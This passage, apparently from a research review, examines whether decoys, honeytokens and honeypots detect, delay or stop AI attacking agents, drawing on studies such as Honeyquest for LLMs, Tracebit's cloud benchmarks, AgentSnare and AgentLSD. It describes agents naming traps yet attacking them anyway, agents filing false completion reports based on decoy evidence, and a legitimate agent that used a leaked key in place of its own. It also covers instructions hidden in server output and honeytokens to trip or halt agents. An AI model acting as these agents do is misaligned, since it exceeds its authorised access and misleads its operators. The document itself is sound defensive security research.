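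An organization can easily neglect these duties when it measures success by the number of decoys it has installed. Morishita and colleagues found an unusually high concentration of poorly disguised honeypots in Taiwan. A researcher at a Taiwanese university suggested that the reason might be government-supported projects encouraging organizations to set up honeypots. This explanation is unconfirmed, but it is relevant to Britain's planned national deployment, whose decoys will all need maintenance.

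## Do AI agents take the bait, and does a warning change that?

In 2026, two security companies repeated well-known deception experiments with AI models in place of people. Horizon3.ai gave models the Honeyquest questionnaire, and Tracebit sent AI agents to attack a cloud account in an experiment modeled on the Tularosa Study. The models readily took the bait in both, but the two studies seem to conflict on whether an AI attacker behaves differently when it suspects a decoy.

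### The Honeyquest questionnaire with 21 models

In *Honeyquest for LLMs*, Prinos, Brush and Denton of Horizon3.ai had 21 models from 10 providers mark targets and traps in the same 174 short texts as the 47 people in the original study. The models gave 10,962 answers, which works out to three per model for each text. Horizon3.ai, which sells automated attack testing, published the results in its white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026).

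When a text contained a decoy, the models marked it for attack 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The gap was large for every kind of text.

| Kind of text | Decoys attacked by models | Decoys attacked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of files | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings (.htaccess files) | 87% | 54% |
| Web server replies | 84% | 36% |
| Web requests | 70% | 30% |
| All | 78.5% | 37% |

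Rates for individual models ranged from 61% (Kimi K2 Thinking) to 92% (four models, including Claude Opus 4.6). The white paper concludes that all 21 took more bait than "the best human attackers", but the 37% is an average over all the human participants, so some people may have taken more bait than some models.

Much of the difference between models and people arises because the models marked more of everything. They also marked 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for people, which made them 1.8 times as likely to mark a real weakness. They were 2.1 times as likely to mark a decoy. People attacked decoys somewhat less often than real weaknesses, while models attacked both at about the same rate.

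The white paper advises defenders to make bait obvious, because models took conspicuous passwords and keys 83 to 100% of the time. It says people "recognize" the same bait 46 to 66% of the time, but those figures match the shares of people in the original study who marked "passwords.txt" and "private-key.pem" for attack. The white paper therefore seems to have mislabeled people who took the bait as people who recognized it. Obvious bait still worked better on models than on people, but by a smaller margin than the white paper's wording implies.

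It also concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting decoys. That holds across the whole group, but in two of the model families, newer versions took less bait. Claude Opus's rate fell from 92% in version 4.6 to 77% in 4.7 and 73% in 4.8, and GPT's fell from 82% in 5.4 to 72% in 5.5. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but newer models have since replaced all five, so defenders should not assume that current models take as much bait.

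### Naming a trap and attacking it anyway

The models often mentioned traps in their written reasoning, but when they did, they still attacked 73.4% of the time and avoided the trap only about 20% of the time. Prinos and colleagues call this the "recognition–action gap" and consider it their most important finding for defenders, because it suggests that even an attacker who recognizes a decoy will set it off.

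Across all 21 models, there was almost no correlation between recognizing traps and avoiding them (*r* = 0.08, p = 0.73). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 named a trap in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of the decoys, while Llama 4 Maverick named one in only 10% and attacked 68%. With so few models, though, the data would fit a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5.

This correlation also can't show whether a given model is less likely to attack a decoy after naming it as a trap. The closest available comparison is between the 73.4% attack rate after a model named a trap and the 78.5% rate overall. This suggests that naming a trap makes little difference, unless models mostly name traps in the texts where the bait is most tempting.

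The size of the gap also depends on what counts as recognition. The white paper quotes answers from three named models, and only one, Claude Opus 4.7, suspected the line it attacked. It noticed an absurdly old version of the Apache web server, considered that it might be a honeypot, and judged it "worth probing". Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as decoys and then attacked a third, which was also a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the trap, writing that nothing in the text looked like deliberate bait. If the 73.4% includes answers like Kimi's, it overstates how often models attack a line they suspect.

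A model can also have a good reason to attack a suspected decoy. Like most experiments with people, the questionnaire has no penalty for touching a decoy, so even a perfect reasoner would mark many lines it believed were probably traps.

The gap might therefore be a sensible response to a test without penalties, or a real failure to act on a suspicion. Researchers could find out by telling the models that they lose points for each decoy they mark. If the models then avoided the traps they had named, defenders could expect the gap to shrink whenever an attacker tells an agent to stay hidden.

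### Decoys next to real weaknesses

When a decoy appeared in the same text as a real weakness, people marked the weakness 22% less often. The models marked it 9.9% more often, but that change was not statistically significant. The white paper explains that an AI agent can work in parallel, so it goes after both the bait and the real weakness.

The questionnaire can't test that explanation, because the models only marked lines and never carried out an attack. A simpler explanation is that models mark many lines in each answer, so marking a decoy doesn't stop them from marking the real weakness too. The result is a good reason not to rely on decoys to hide real weaknesses from AI attackers, but it doesn't show how a live agent would divide its effort between the two.

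### What a questionnaire leaves out

The models had little chance to behave like agents. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn, with a fixed prompt and no tools or memory. The questions covered only reconnaissance, the stage at which an attacker looks for a way in. Prinos and colleagues themselves call for tests with live agents that work over many steps.

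The questionnaire shows the model every decoy, but a live agent may never run the command that would reveal one. A live agent that does touch a decoy can also learn from the result. It can try a password, see an error, conclude that the password was planted, and move on. The questionnaire would record this only as an attack on a decoy.

*AgentLSD* (2026) tested agents on live hacking challenges that contained decoy web pages and honeytokens. An agent counted as taking the bait if it sent at least one request to a decoy. DeepSeek-V4 did so in 57% of the runs with decoys, GPT-OSS 120B in 47% and Gemma-4 31B in 39%. GPT-OSS 120B also answered the Honeyquest questionnaire, where it attacked 79% of the decoys. The two tests used different decoys, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the lower rate in the live challenges is a reason to doubt that questionnaire percentages apply to live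 attacks.

The agents in these challenges seem to have acted on their suspicions only after touching a decoy. Gemma and DeepSeek used more reasoning than usual when they first reached one, and a manual review suggested they often recognized the deception. DeepSeek solved the challenge about as often when it took the bait (87%) as when it did not (85%), but GPT-OSS 120B solved 28% of challenges when it took the bait and 65% when it did not. *AgentLSD* concludes that success depended less on avoiding decoys than on leaving them.

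This comparison is not randomized. An agent struggling with a challenge may try more pages and so touch more decoys, which would produce the same pattern even if the decoys did no harm. But for a defender who only wants an alert, it does not matter whether the agent later realizes its mistake.

### Ten models in a live cloud account

In June 2026, Tracebit, which sells decoys for cloud accounts, reported on a test in which it sent ten leading models to attack a live Amazon Web Services account. Tracebit had a strong interest in the outcome, because it describes AI attackers as an "existential threat" to a company like itself.

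Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), a follow-up from July, describes the test environment, an account with about 300 resources, such as databases and stored secrets. Their names and settings resembled those of a real company. Tracebit had misconfigured some of them to create ten possible attack routes. Each agent started with keys to an identity that had few permissions. Its instructions were to act as a red teamer, explore the account fully, and have the greatest possible impact without destroying anything, while staying stealthy where possible.

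Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* reports a June benchmark of 951 runs, in which agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator access. In 95.9% of the runs where the agent gained that access, it touched a decoy before its first critical action, with a median lead of eight minutes. The median time to the first touch was under two minutes.

Brucato (2026) makes clear in *Webinar* that the 95.9% covers only "compromising runs", not all 951 runs. These runs matter most to a defender, because an agent that makes no progress does little harm. But an agent that gains administrator access has usually explored widely, which gives it more chances to touch a decoy. The figure therefore doesn't show how often less successful agents would set off an alert.

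This is still better evidence than a company's count of its own alerts, because Tracebit knew how many attacks had taken place. The main weakness is that Tracebit's instructions encouraged agents to look everywhere. An agent told to copy one particular database, with a good idea of where to find it, might read far fewer secrets. Tracebit also built the account itself and chose where to put the decoys.

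The median lead of eight minutes would not always be enough time to respond, because half of the measured leads were shorter and alerts can be delayed. Thinkst's fake Amazon keys, for example, can take up to 30 minutes to raise an alert.

### The effect of a warning in the cloud test

Tracebit also told some agents that deception might be present, and reports that this warning reduced the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%. Full compromise means the agent gained administrator access and left itself a lasting way back into the account.

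This result comes from 599 scored runs, not the 951 behind the detection figures. They covered ten models and four conditions, with about 15 runs for each model in each condition. If the comparison is between two of the conditions, about 30 of 150 runs ended in full compromise without the warning and four or five of 150 with it. If it combines the conditions in pairs, the numbers are about 60 and 9 out of 300. Either difference is much too large to be due to chance.

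The result may not apply to all ten models, however. In the July follow-up, the five strongest models fully compromised an account without decoys or warnings 36% of the time on average. If they did about as well in June and the other five almost never succeeded, the average for all ten would be about 18%, close to the reported 20%. The weaker models' success rate would then have been too low for the warning to reduce it much, and the result would reflect the behavior of about five models.

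### Do the two studies really conflict?

In the Horizon3.ai study, models that suspected a trap mostly attacked anyway, but in Tracebit's, agents warned of possible traps achieved much less. hrbrmstr considers this the most practically interesting conflict in the research because it affects whether defenders should announce their decoys. Prinos and colleagues suggest that the test environment, the prompts or the types of decoy could explain the difference, and call for further work to find out.

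Part of the conflict disappears when we compare what each company measured.

| | *Honeyquest for LLMs* | Tracebit's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the suspicion | The model's own reasoning | A statement from the experimenters |
| Comparison without a warning | None, since the task asks every model to look for traps | Yes |
| Main outcome | Whether the model marks a decoy for attack | Whether the agent fully compromises the account |
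| Consequence of touching a decoy | None | None, but the instructions ask for stealth |

Both results could be true of the same agent. A warned agent might touch as many decoys as before and still fail to take over the account, because it wastes effort or distrusts real opportunities. Something similar happened in the Tularosa Study, where participants who knew deception was possible touched decoys sooner than the others did. Tracebit's drop from 20% to 3% was in successful attacks, and the number of decoys touched could have risen or fallen.

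The questionnaire also can't measure the effect of a warning, because it prompted all 21 models, like the people before them, to look for traps. Without the option to mark traps, the models might have attacked even more decoys.

#### Questionnaire or live task

A warning can change a model's choice even without a live task. In *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*, Tracebit's co-founder Cox (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help attacking several resources in a cloud account. The model completely reversed its advice when reminded that one of them might be a honeypot. This was a single example with one older model, but it counts against one possible explanation, that warnings only work in a live task, where the agent has time to act on them.

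#### The wording of the prompt

*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested three open models with different prompts. A warning about honeypots made the models avoid 23% of the targets they had chosen to attack, or 40% if the prompt also explained how to recognize honeypots. The avoided targets included real services as well as decoys.

In the same experiment, the warned models still chose to attack 21 to 27% of the machines they had identified as honeypots, compared with 73.4% in the Horizon3.ai study. Even the lower rate may overstate the problem, because sabotaging a honeypot was a legitimate choice in the experiment. Warnings can therefore work even though models still attack some machines they recognize as decoys.

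#### The type of decoy

A warning should hinder attackers most when they can't tell decoys from real assets, because avoiding decoys then means giving up some real targets too. A cautious attacker can avoid obvious decoys and lose nothing. Many of the Honeyquest decoys were conspicuous, such as a file called "passwords.txt", whereas Tracebit designs its decoys to blend in with a customer's account.

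A later experiment shows how often agents can fail when they distrust real targets. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes a forged security report that labeled real targets as decoys. Four models achieved at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, much as the red teamers in the Tularosa pilot mistook real machines for decoys.

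The forged report was more specific than a general warning, and Tracebit highlights only four of the seven models it tested, so the average effect could be smaller. Still, the experiment supports the idea that a warning can protect real assets by making an agent doubt them. Tracebit also says it has found more capable models harder to deceive, which fits the decline across versions of Claude Opus and GPT in the questionnaire.

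#### A warning as an instruction to be careful

Language models are trained to follow instructions, so an agent may take a sentence about deception as a request to be careful. Caution would especially lower the rate of full compromise, which requires the agent to leave a lasting way back into the account. A careful agent might gain administrator access and then decide that this last step is too risky, even if it doesn't reason about decoys in particular.

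The penalty for touching a decoy could explain both companies' results. In the earlier example of a password worth 100, an attacker that would lose 50 by touching a decoy should try the password only if the chance that it is real is above 34%. Suppose an agent that wants to remain hidden puts that chance at 50% without a warning and at 30% with one. The warning would stop it from trying the password, even if the password was real.

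In Honeyquest's questionnaire, where touching a decoy carries no penalty, the same agent would attack at either estimate. The same suspicion would therefore stop an attack in Tracebit's account but have no visible effect in Honeyquest. This is the simplest way to reconcile the two studies, but neither tested it. Tracebit's agents faced no real penalty either, so the explanation holds only if they took the request for stealth seriously.

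An experiment with three groups of live agents could distinguish between these explanations. One group would receive no warning, another would be told that deception might be present, and the third would receive an equally long instruction to be careful that didn't mention deception. If the second and third groups did equally badly, caution would explain the effect. The researchers should also count touches of decoys and of real assets separately, because a warning that protects real assets might also reduce alerts.

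Even if the effect is real, an outside attacker's agent may not respond in the same way to a defender's warning. Tracebit could warn its agents in their prompts, but a defender cannot do that with an attacker's agent. The defender can only announce the decoys publicly or leave a notice where the agent will find it, and the agent may give either one less weight than its own instructions. Cox expects even unsophisticated attackers to add reminders about deception to their own agents' prompts, and Tracebit's later results suggest that this could make those agents less successful. A company that monitors its own agents could put such a warning directly in their instructions.

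### AI attackers on the open internet

In all of these tests, researchers chose the models and gave them their tasks. To learn about real attackers, some researchers have built honeypots that try to tell AI agents apart from people and ordinary scripts.

Reworr and Volkov ran one of the first honeypots for AI agents, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024). They put deliberately vulnerable servers on the internet and hid instructions in the text the servers sent back. An ordinary script ignores such instructions, but a language model may follow them. The researchers also timed the responses, because a model can usually reply faster than a person can read and type. In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight potential AI agents, or about one per million attempts. Palisade Research's dashboard for the project later showed a total of 16,629,593 interactions.

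The one-in-a-million figure counts agents per attempt, not per attacker. A simple script can make thousands of attempts, so AI agents were probably a larger share of attackers than of attempts. The hidden instructions must also have missed some agents, but even if they worked on only one in ten, there would have been only about 80 agents in eight million attempts. AI attackers were almost certainly rare on these servers in 2024, but the servers were random, low-value targets. An attacker with an expensive agent might have aimed it at a particular company instead.

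The method has also become less reliable. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden instructions often fail against leading models such as Claude Opus 5 and immediately reveal that the environment is hostile. A low count today could therefore mean either that few AI agents visited or that most visitors recognized the trick.

Pasquini and colleagues instead built decoy services that ask for information before handing over fake credentials. A service might require the visitor to name the AI model it uses or to write a short justification for its request. In tests with 15 models, agents named a model in 95% of runs and gave their true name at some point in 89%. The researchers could identify the model about 90% of the time by combining these declarations with differences in writing style. When told to hide their identity, agents made uninformative declarations,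 but their writing still gave useful clues. The researchers ran these agents themselves, so the results show that the method can work but not how many real attackers it would find.

More recent reports leave little doubt that real attackers use AI agents. In *Proof Over Prediction*, Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on a worldwide network of honeypots that imitate AI services. It found attackers using hijacked AI services to run autonomous agents against other organizations. In October, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) described an agent built to carry out a complete attack without human help.

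These reports suggest that the 2024 count is out of date, but they don't provide a better one. Zenity's 10,000 attempts are attacks on AI services by any kind of attacker, including people and scripts. Its honeypots also mainly show what attackers do with a stolen AI service, not how an attacking agent reacts to finding a decoy inside a company's network.

Investigators could measure the detection rate for AI attackers as they would for people, by counting how many intrusions discovered by other means had also set off a decoy. But they would first have to establish that an AI agent carried out each intrusion, which is difficult when the victim sees only the commands that reached its own machines.

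## Do decoys stop or delay AI agents?

An AI agent that touches a decoy alerts the defender, but the alert alone does not end the attack. Decoys can do more if they lead the agent away from real targets or slow it down until someone responds. Most experiments look for these effects by comparing a system with decoys to one with no defense. A real defender can also harden the system by finding and removing real weaknesses. Decoys are worth adding if they achieve something that hardening does not.

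### Decoys compared with hardening

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) made this comparison with a small web service that held invented records. Exporting the records required a secret key, which a debug page displayed by mistake. The attacker was a version of the Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior. Its instructions gave the addresses of the debug page and the export function. It attacked the service 20 times under each of three conditions.

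| Condition | What the debug page returned | Runs in which the agent stole records | Runs in which the defense cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening | An error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening and a honeytoken | A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The middle condition shows that hardening alone was enough to prevent the 20 thefts. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have made it look as if the honeytoken had prevented them. The honeytoken's contribution was to identify the attacker, though it missed one agent that read the debug page but then submitted a different credential.

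The experiment's design made this result almost inevitable, though, because the service had only one weakness, and removing it left no thefts for a honeytoken to prevent. Real networks also have weaknesses that the defender hasn't found, a case Ghifiardi did not test. Suppose agents still find another way into a hardened network half the time. If a honeytoken caught 95% of those agents before they got in, and the defense cut them off immediately, thefts would fall from 50% to 2.5%.

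The results may not carry over to leading models, which are far larger. A stronger agent might recognize the fake key, or try something else when the debug page returned an error. Ghifiardi also found that small models sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to the defense, such as requesting the wrong address. Such failures can make any defense look effective.

### Decoys beside the agent's path

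The honeytoken worked so reliably because it replaced the leaked key on a page the agent had good reason to open. In an earlier exploratory test, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and put decoys elsewhere, including an outdated interface that led nowhere and a backup file with a fake key. A 9.7-billion-parameter model read the real key and exported the records in six requests, without touching a decoy. It did the same in a second run, in which the outdated interface could generate endless false leads.

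These are single runs, and in the one run without decoys, the same model stole nothing because it kept requesting the wrong address. We can't tell from these runs how often agents skip decoys, but they show that an agent with a working route doesn't need to explore.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested decoy placement and realism with stronger models in *AgentSnare*. They gave four models three attempts each at 15 web applications with real, documented flaws. The table shows how many applications each model broke into.

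| Defense | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax M3 | GLM-5.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed decoys and traps | 13 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie (scripted fake computer) | 9 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd (fake computer run by a language model) | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 60 |

The fixed decoys made no difference to any model's total, even with all 13 in place at once. The agents' records suggest why. Agents ignored six of the 13 decoys because those were irrelevant to what they were trying at the time. They abandoned another five, such as fake login accounts, after one or two checks. The last two failed because the agent already had a working attack and kept using it.

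The other three defenses gave agents a fake computer to explore and advertised it in places that attackers routinely inspect. When an agent in AgentSnare opens a file that does not exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent seems to be looking for. A separate program records every invented detail so that later commands return consistent results. The flaws in the real applications remained open throughout, but no agent exploited one.

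Despite that zero, AgentSnare might not stop a determined attacker. Each attempt was limited to 200 tool calls, and AgentSnare absorbed half of the calls agents made. Agents also often reported success, and 648 of their 724 completion reports relied on evidence from the decoy. A human operator who found that the stolen data was worthless could send the agent back. Most of the evidence also comes from Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3, because the other two models rarely succeeded even without a defense.

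Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tried an agent that actively looks for honeypots. It broke into three of the 15 applications with no defense and none with AgentSnare, a difference that could be due to chance. It relied on decoy evidence in 78% of its completion reports, compared with 97% for the same model without this checking.

A decoy web page had a smaller effect in *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026), which tested eight attack programs, each with two models, against an application that had a vulnerable page and a separate decoy page. The programs stole the target data in 46 of 48 runs without a defense, 44 with a fixed decoy, and 38 with a decoy that adapted its answers to the agent. Two programs account for six of the eight thefts that the adaptive decoy seems to have prevented. In the 18 runs with Claude models, the adaptive decoy reduced thefts only from 17 to 16.

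Attackers who already know the network can avoid decoys more easily. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) tested scripted attackers on a simulated network modeled on that of Equifax, the credit agency breached in 2017. The same decoys caused a 49% delay for an attacker that had to explore the network, but only about a 2.5% delay for one that knew the layout, which touched decoys only after it had stolen all the data. A company's own AI agent may have similar knowledge, so decoys off its normal routes might never detect it.

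### A small early test with a language model

Singer and colleagues also ran one of the earliest tests of decoys against an attacking language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of the 10 runs with each of three decoy strategies. They conclude that deception can thwart such attackers.

These numbers are too small to show that decoys had an effect. If decoys had no effect and two of the 20 runs were going to succeed anyway, both would fall among the ten runs without decoys 24% of the time. Combining the three strategies gives two successes in 10 runs without decoys and none in 30 runs with them, which would still happen by chance about 6% of the time. Because the agent usually fails even without decoys, a defense has little room to lower its success rate.

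The same test gives better evidence of delay. With decoys present, the agent directed about 90% of its commands at them. It could have used those commands on real machines, although a faster or more persistent agent might have issued more commands to compensate.

### How much work decoys add

*AgentLSD* measured the extra work by giving agents the same hacking challenges with and without a planted trap, a fairer test than comparing agents that took the bait with agents that didn't. GPT-OSS 120B was again by far the most affected. Traps offering a false goal or a tempting false lead removed roughly half to two-thirds of its successes, while Gemma-4 31B lost almost none of its own.

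GPT-OSS seems to have had trouble leaving decoys. It typically spent about 14 steps on decoy pages, compared with about four each for Gemma and DeepSeek-V4.

Agents that still solved the challenge typically needed 20 more turns (calls to the model). Successful runs without traps usually took 10 to 30 turns, so the traps roughly doubled the work. A false error page increased Gemma's turns on one easy challenge from about 10 to 49, but Gemma still succeeded in all five attempts. The experiment had no comparison pages with harmless additions, so some of the extra turns may have come from having more to read.

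Doubling an agent's work may not give a defender much time. Every run in *AgentLSD* had a 30-minute limit, so decoys delayed successful agents by minutes at most. A decoy that doubles the work of a long intrusion might delay a human attacker by days.

### Nine traps in a cloud account

Tracebit's October 2026 experiment tested whether stronger traps can delay agents longer or stop their attacks. Tracebit ran seven models a total of 773 times against vulnerable Amazon cloud accounts, with a two-hour limit. Agents could complete up to nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. Tracebit tested nine traps separately and together, including the forged security report that labeled real targets as decoys, encrypted files that the agent could crack, and a recovery service that kept it waiting.

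The baseline accounts already contained ordinary honeytokens, so the experiment measured what the traps added. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 baseline runs. Honeytokens therefore did almost nothing to stop these agents when nobody responded to the alerts, even though such decoys are good at detecting them.

With all nine traps in place, agents reached an objective in only 13 of 70 runs, and the average number of objectives per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23. The effect varied greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek had succeeded in 39 of 40 baseline runs and never succeeded with the traps. The other three models had succeeded in all 31 baseline runs, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, still succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with the traps, though its average fell from 2.4 objectives per run to 1.1.

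Astra's result fits Tracebit's view that more capable models are harder to deceive, but a second experiment suggests that the software around a model matters too. ARTEX is an open-source program that coordinates a team of attacking agents, and both criminals and spies have used it in real intrusions. In Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, agents running a version of ARTEX reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without decoys and in 11 of 59 runs with all nine decoys.

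| Model | Successful runs with nine traps, October test | Successful runs with nine traps, ARTEX test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | 3 of 10 | Not tested |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | None | 1 of 10 |
| Kimi | None | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen | None | 2 of 10 |
| DeepSeek | None | 2 of 10 |

Astra went from the least affected model to the most affected. Capability alone therefore doesn't predict how well an agent copes with traps, and a defender can't assume that results for a model will hold when an attacker runs it with different software. All 59 ARTEX runs also touched a honeytoken, most within five minutes, so the decoys detected agents more consistently than they stopped them.

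Some of the individual traps only delayed agents. The encrypted files increased GLM-5.3's average time to its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but it reached an objective in all ten runs either way. That delay could give a security team that needs 20 minutes to respond enough time to stop the attack.

Average times can also mislead, because they leave out the runs that never reached an objective. A trap that stopped only the slowest runs would make the average attack look faster. A safer measure is the share of all runs that had succeeded by a given time. After five minutes, agents had reached an objective in 41 of 71 baseline runs and in none of the 70 runs with all nine traps.

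A trap can also help an agent that recognizes it. According to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, a fuller account of the October tests, Astra reached objectives sooner when it found the forged security report. Tracebit does not explain why, but the report named resources that really were vulnerable, so an agent that didn't believe the warnings would have had a list of targets.

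The traps also raised the average cost per completed objective across six models from $1.33 to $31.10. This increase might matter to someone attacking thousands of accounts at random, but $31 is a trivial price for access to a valuable company.

Tracebit excluded runs in which the model refused to attack or its provider blocked it, so the results describe agents that were willing and able to continue. This is sensible, because counting refusals unrelated to the traps would make the traps look more effective than they are. But if a trap caused some refusals, excluding those runs would hide part of its effect.

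Scoring errors are another possible problem. While building its test environment, Tracebit found that agents sometimes completed attacks that its scoring program did not detect, or used access left behind by earlier agents. Tracebit now gives every run a fresh environment. Errors that affected all conditions equally would not explain such large differences.

Tracebit also didn't test removing some of the weaknesses instead of adding traps, so the experiment doesn't show whether a company would prevent more damage by spending a week building nine traps or a week fixing permissions.

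### Cutting the attacker off

In the tests so far, the decoys mostly had to stop the agent by themselves. A defender can instead treat contact with a decoy as a signal to remove the attacker. In Singer and colleagues' tests with scripted attackers, fixed decoys usually delayed the attack without preventing it. Defenses that also restored any machine that had touched a decoy stopped many of the attacks.

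Ghifiardi measured how fast such a response can be. The test ran on Google Cloud and used a scripted attacker with a valid key, so that only detection could stop it. The attacker logged in to a decoy built with OpenCanary, a free honeypot program. The decoy alerted the gateway controlling access to the records. The gateway revoked the attacker's access and refused its next export at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. A legitimate user on the same system completed all 100 of its requests.

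This is one measurement, and an earlier version of the system took 266 milliseconds. Neither test put the system under heavy load. They still show that a defense can respond in far less than the eight minutes that Tracebit's honeytokens typically gave defenders in its June benchmark. The slow steps are delivering alerts from cloud logs and waiting for a person to decide.

Automatic responses make it less important for decoys to delay the agent, but they also make false alarms more harmful, because each one interrupts someone's work. Ghifiardi's system limits the disruption by restoring access after 15 minutes. It also has to identify the attacker correctly. If it identifies attackers by network address, it may cut off innocent users who share the address, and an attacker can start again from a new one.

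### Moving the attacker to a copy

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tried a gentler response. They moved attackers to an isolated copy of the application without telling them. Before the attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read the application's code, predicted where attacks were likely, and designed decoy pages and fake credentials. During the attack, a program called a router monitored each visitor. If a visitor touched a decoy or sent a recognizable attack to one of the predicted weak points, the router sent all their later requests to the copy.

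| Attacker and targets | Real application compromised, no defense | Real application compromised, with defense | Attack succeeded only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 applications | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 applications | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The last column shows that the defense often did not make the attack fail. ARTEX developed a working attack but used it on the wrong target. In the second row, only 31 of the 40 runs with the defense were valid, but none of the invalid runs that the researchers recorded compromised the real application either. The Claude result is less independent because the researchers developed the defense using the same attacker and applications.

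The decoys deserve only part of the credit. The router identified the attacker from recognizable attack traffic in 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, and decoys exposed it in the other 23. An ordinary web firewall might have caught some of the same traffic. Roh and colleagues did not test blocking the attacker as soon as it was identified, which might have protected the real application just as well.

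Moving the attacker to a copy of the application may have two advantages over blocking. A blocked agent can tell that something went wrong and return under a new identity, while one attacking a copy may think it has succeeded. The defender can also watch a working attack on the copy, learn about an unknown flaw, and repair the real application. Neither advantage has been measured. The experiment also simplified routing by giving each attacker its own entrance to the application. On a real website, the router would have to work out which requests came from the same visitor.

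The defense does not seem to divert ordinary visitors. In 117 runs, a program that followed links around the site was never sent to the copy. But this is a very limited test of normal use, because the program did not log in, search or upload files.

### Traps that use a model's safety training

In its first traps, published in July 2026, Tracebit hid short pieces of text in honeytokens to trigger the safety mechanisms of any model that read them, a method that would not work on people. The attack was stopped by these mechanisms, which are designed to keep models from helping with dangerous requests.

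In 152 runs with five leading models, Tracebit found that the traps reduced the share of agents gaining administrator access from 57% to 5%. The share completing at least one attack route fell from 91% to 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the traps and in none with them, while Kimi K2.6 still completed an attack route in 22% of runs, down from 80%. The baseline accounts had no decoys, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the text from that of the honeytoken containing it. The October baseline suggests that the honeytoken alone would have stopped very few agents.

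These traps depend on particular safety mechanisms in the model or in the service that hosts it. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on their own computers can avoid the host's checks and alter the model to refuse less. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports that the July traps failed to stop both the original version of a Qwen model and a version altered this way. Because the original also kept going, the alteration doesn't explain the failure.

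Tracebit then wrote a new trap that gave the agent a forged instruction to stop, which halted both versions in initial tests. The trap may not work for long because, as Pasquini and colleagues note, developers increasingly train models, and build the software around them, to resist instructions hidden in the material they read.

Developers also have good reason to remove the weakness that the July traps exploit. A legitimate agent that stops whenever it reads alarming text is unreliable, and anyone could disable it by planting such text in a file. A better-trained model would distinguish a request for something dangerous from a mere mention of it. The traps could therefore stop working after a routine model update, without any effort from attackers.

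Older traps may already have lost their effect. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) tested 15 techniques that exploited weaknesses of language models, such as limited memory, and reported complete success in protecting 11 practice machines. The 13 fixed decoys and traps that failed to reduce break-ins in the AgentSnare experiment came largely from this work and a similar project. That experiment used different targets and was not a replication, and its researchers wanted to show that their own system was better. Still, the drop from complete success to no measurable effect within about a year suggests that defenders would have to keep retesting such traps against new models.

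Effects that come from the attacker's situation should last longer. Tracebit, which acknowledges its bias on this point, argues that it will be very difficult to train an effective attacker that does not fall for deception, because attackers have to explore and follow promising leads. The argument is convincing for detection, since an agent exploring an unfamiliar network will probably touch some decoys however well trained it is. It is weaker for prevention, because training could teach an agent to abandon false leads quickly. DeepSeek-V4 already came close to this in *AgentLSD*, where taking the bait barely affected its success.

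## What does a touched decoy prove about an AI agent?

Harmless users sometimes touch decoys, and AI agents may do so more often than people, because they search quickly and try whatever might work. Even an agent that uses a decoy deliberately may not intend harm.

### A legitimate agent takes the bait

In November 2026, Ghifiardi ran several AI agents at once against the records service, whose debug page now returned a fake key. One agent in each group was a legitimate user and the others were attackers. Any agent that used the fake key lost access for 15 minutes.

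In a test with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions. It opened the debug page anyway, used the fake key it found there instead of its own, and lost its access. The system cut off five of the six agents in that test, and the legitimate agent was the one false alarm among them.

In a test with a 9.7-billion-parameter model, three of the five attackers used a fake key, and the system cut them off 39 to 59 seconds after a page displayed it to them. The legitimate agent also saw the key but did not use it and kept its access.

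Each test ran only once, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate. A larger model might also be less likely to ignore the key in its instructions. But the first test is a clear exception to the premise that only intruders use decoys. Ghifiardi concludes that when legitimate users include AI agents, defenders should treat the use of a decoy as strong evidence but not proof.

### Coding agents that resemble intruders

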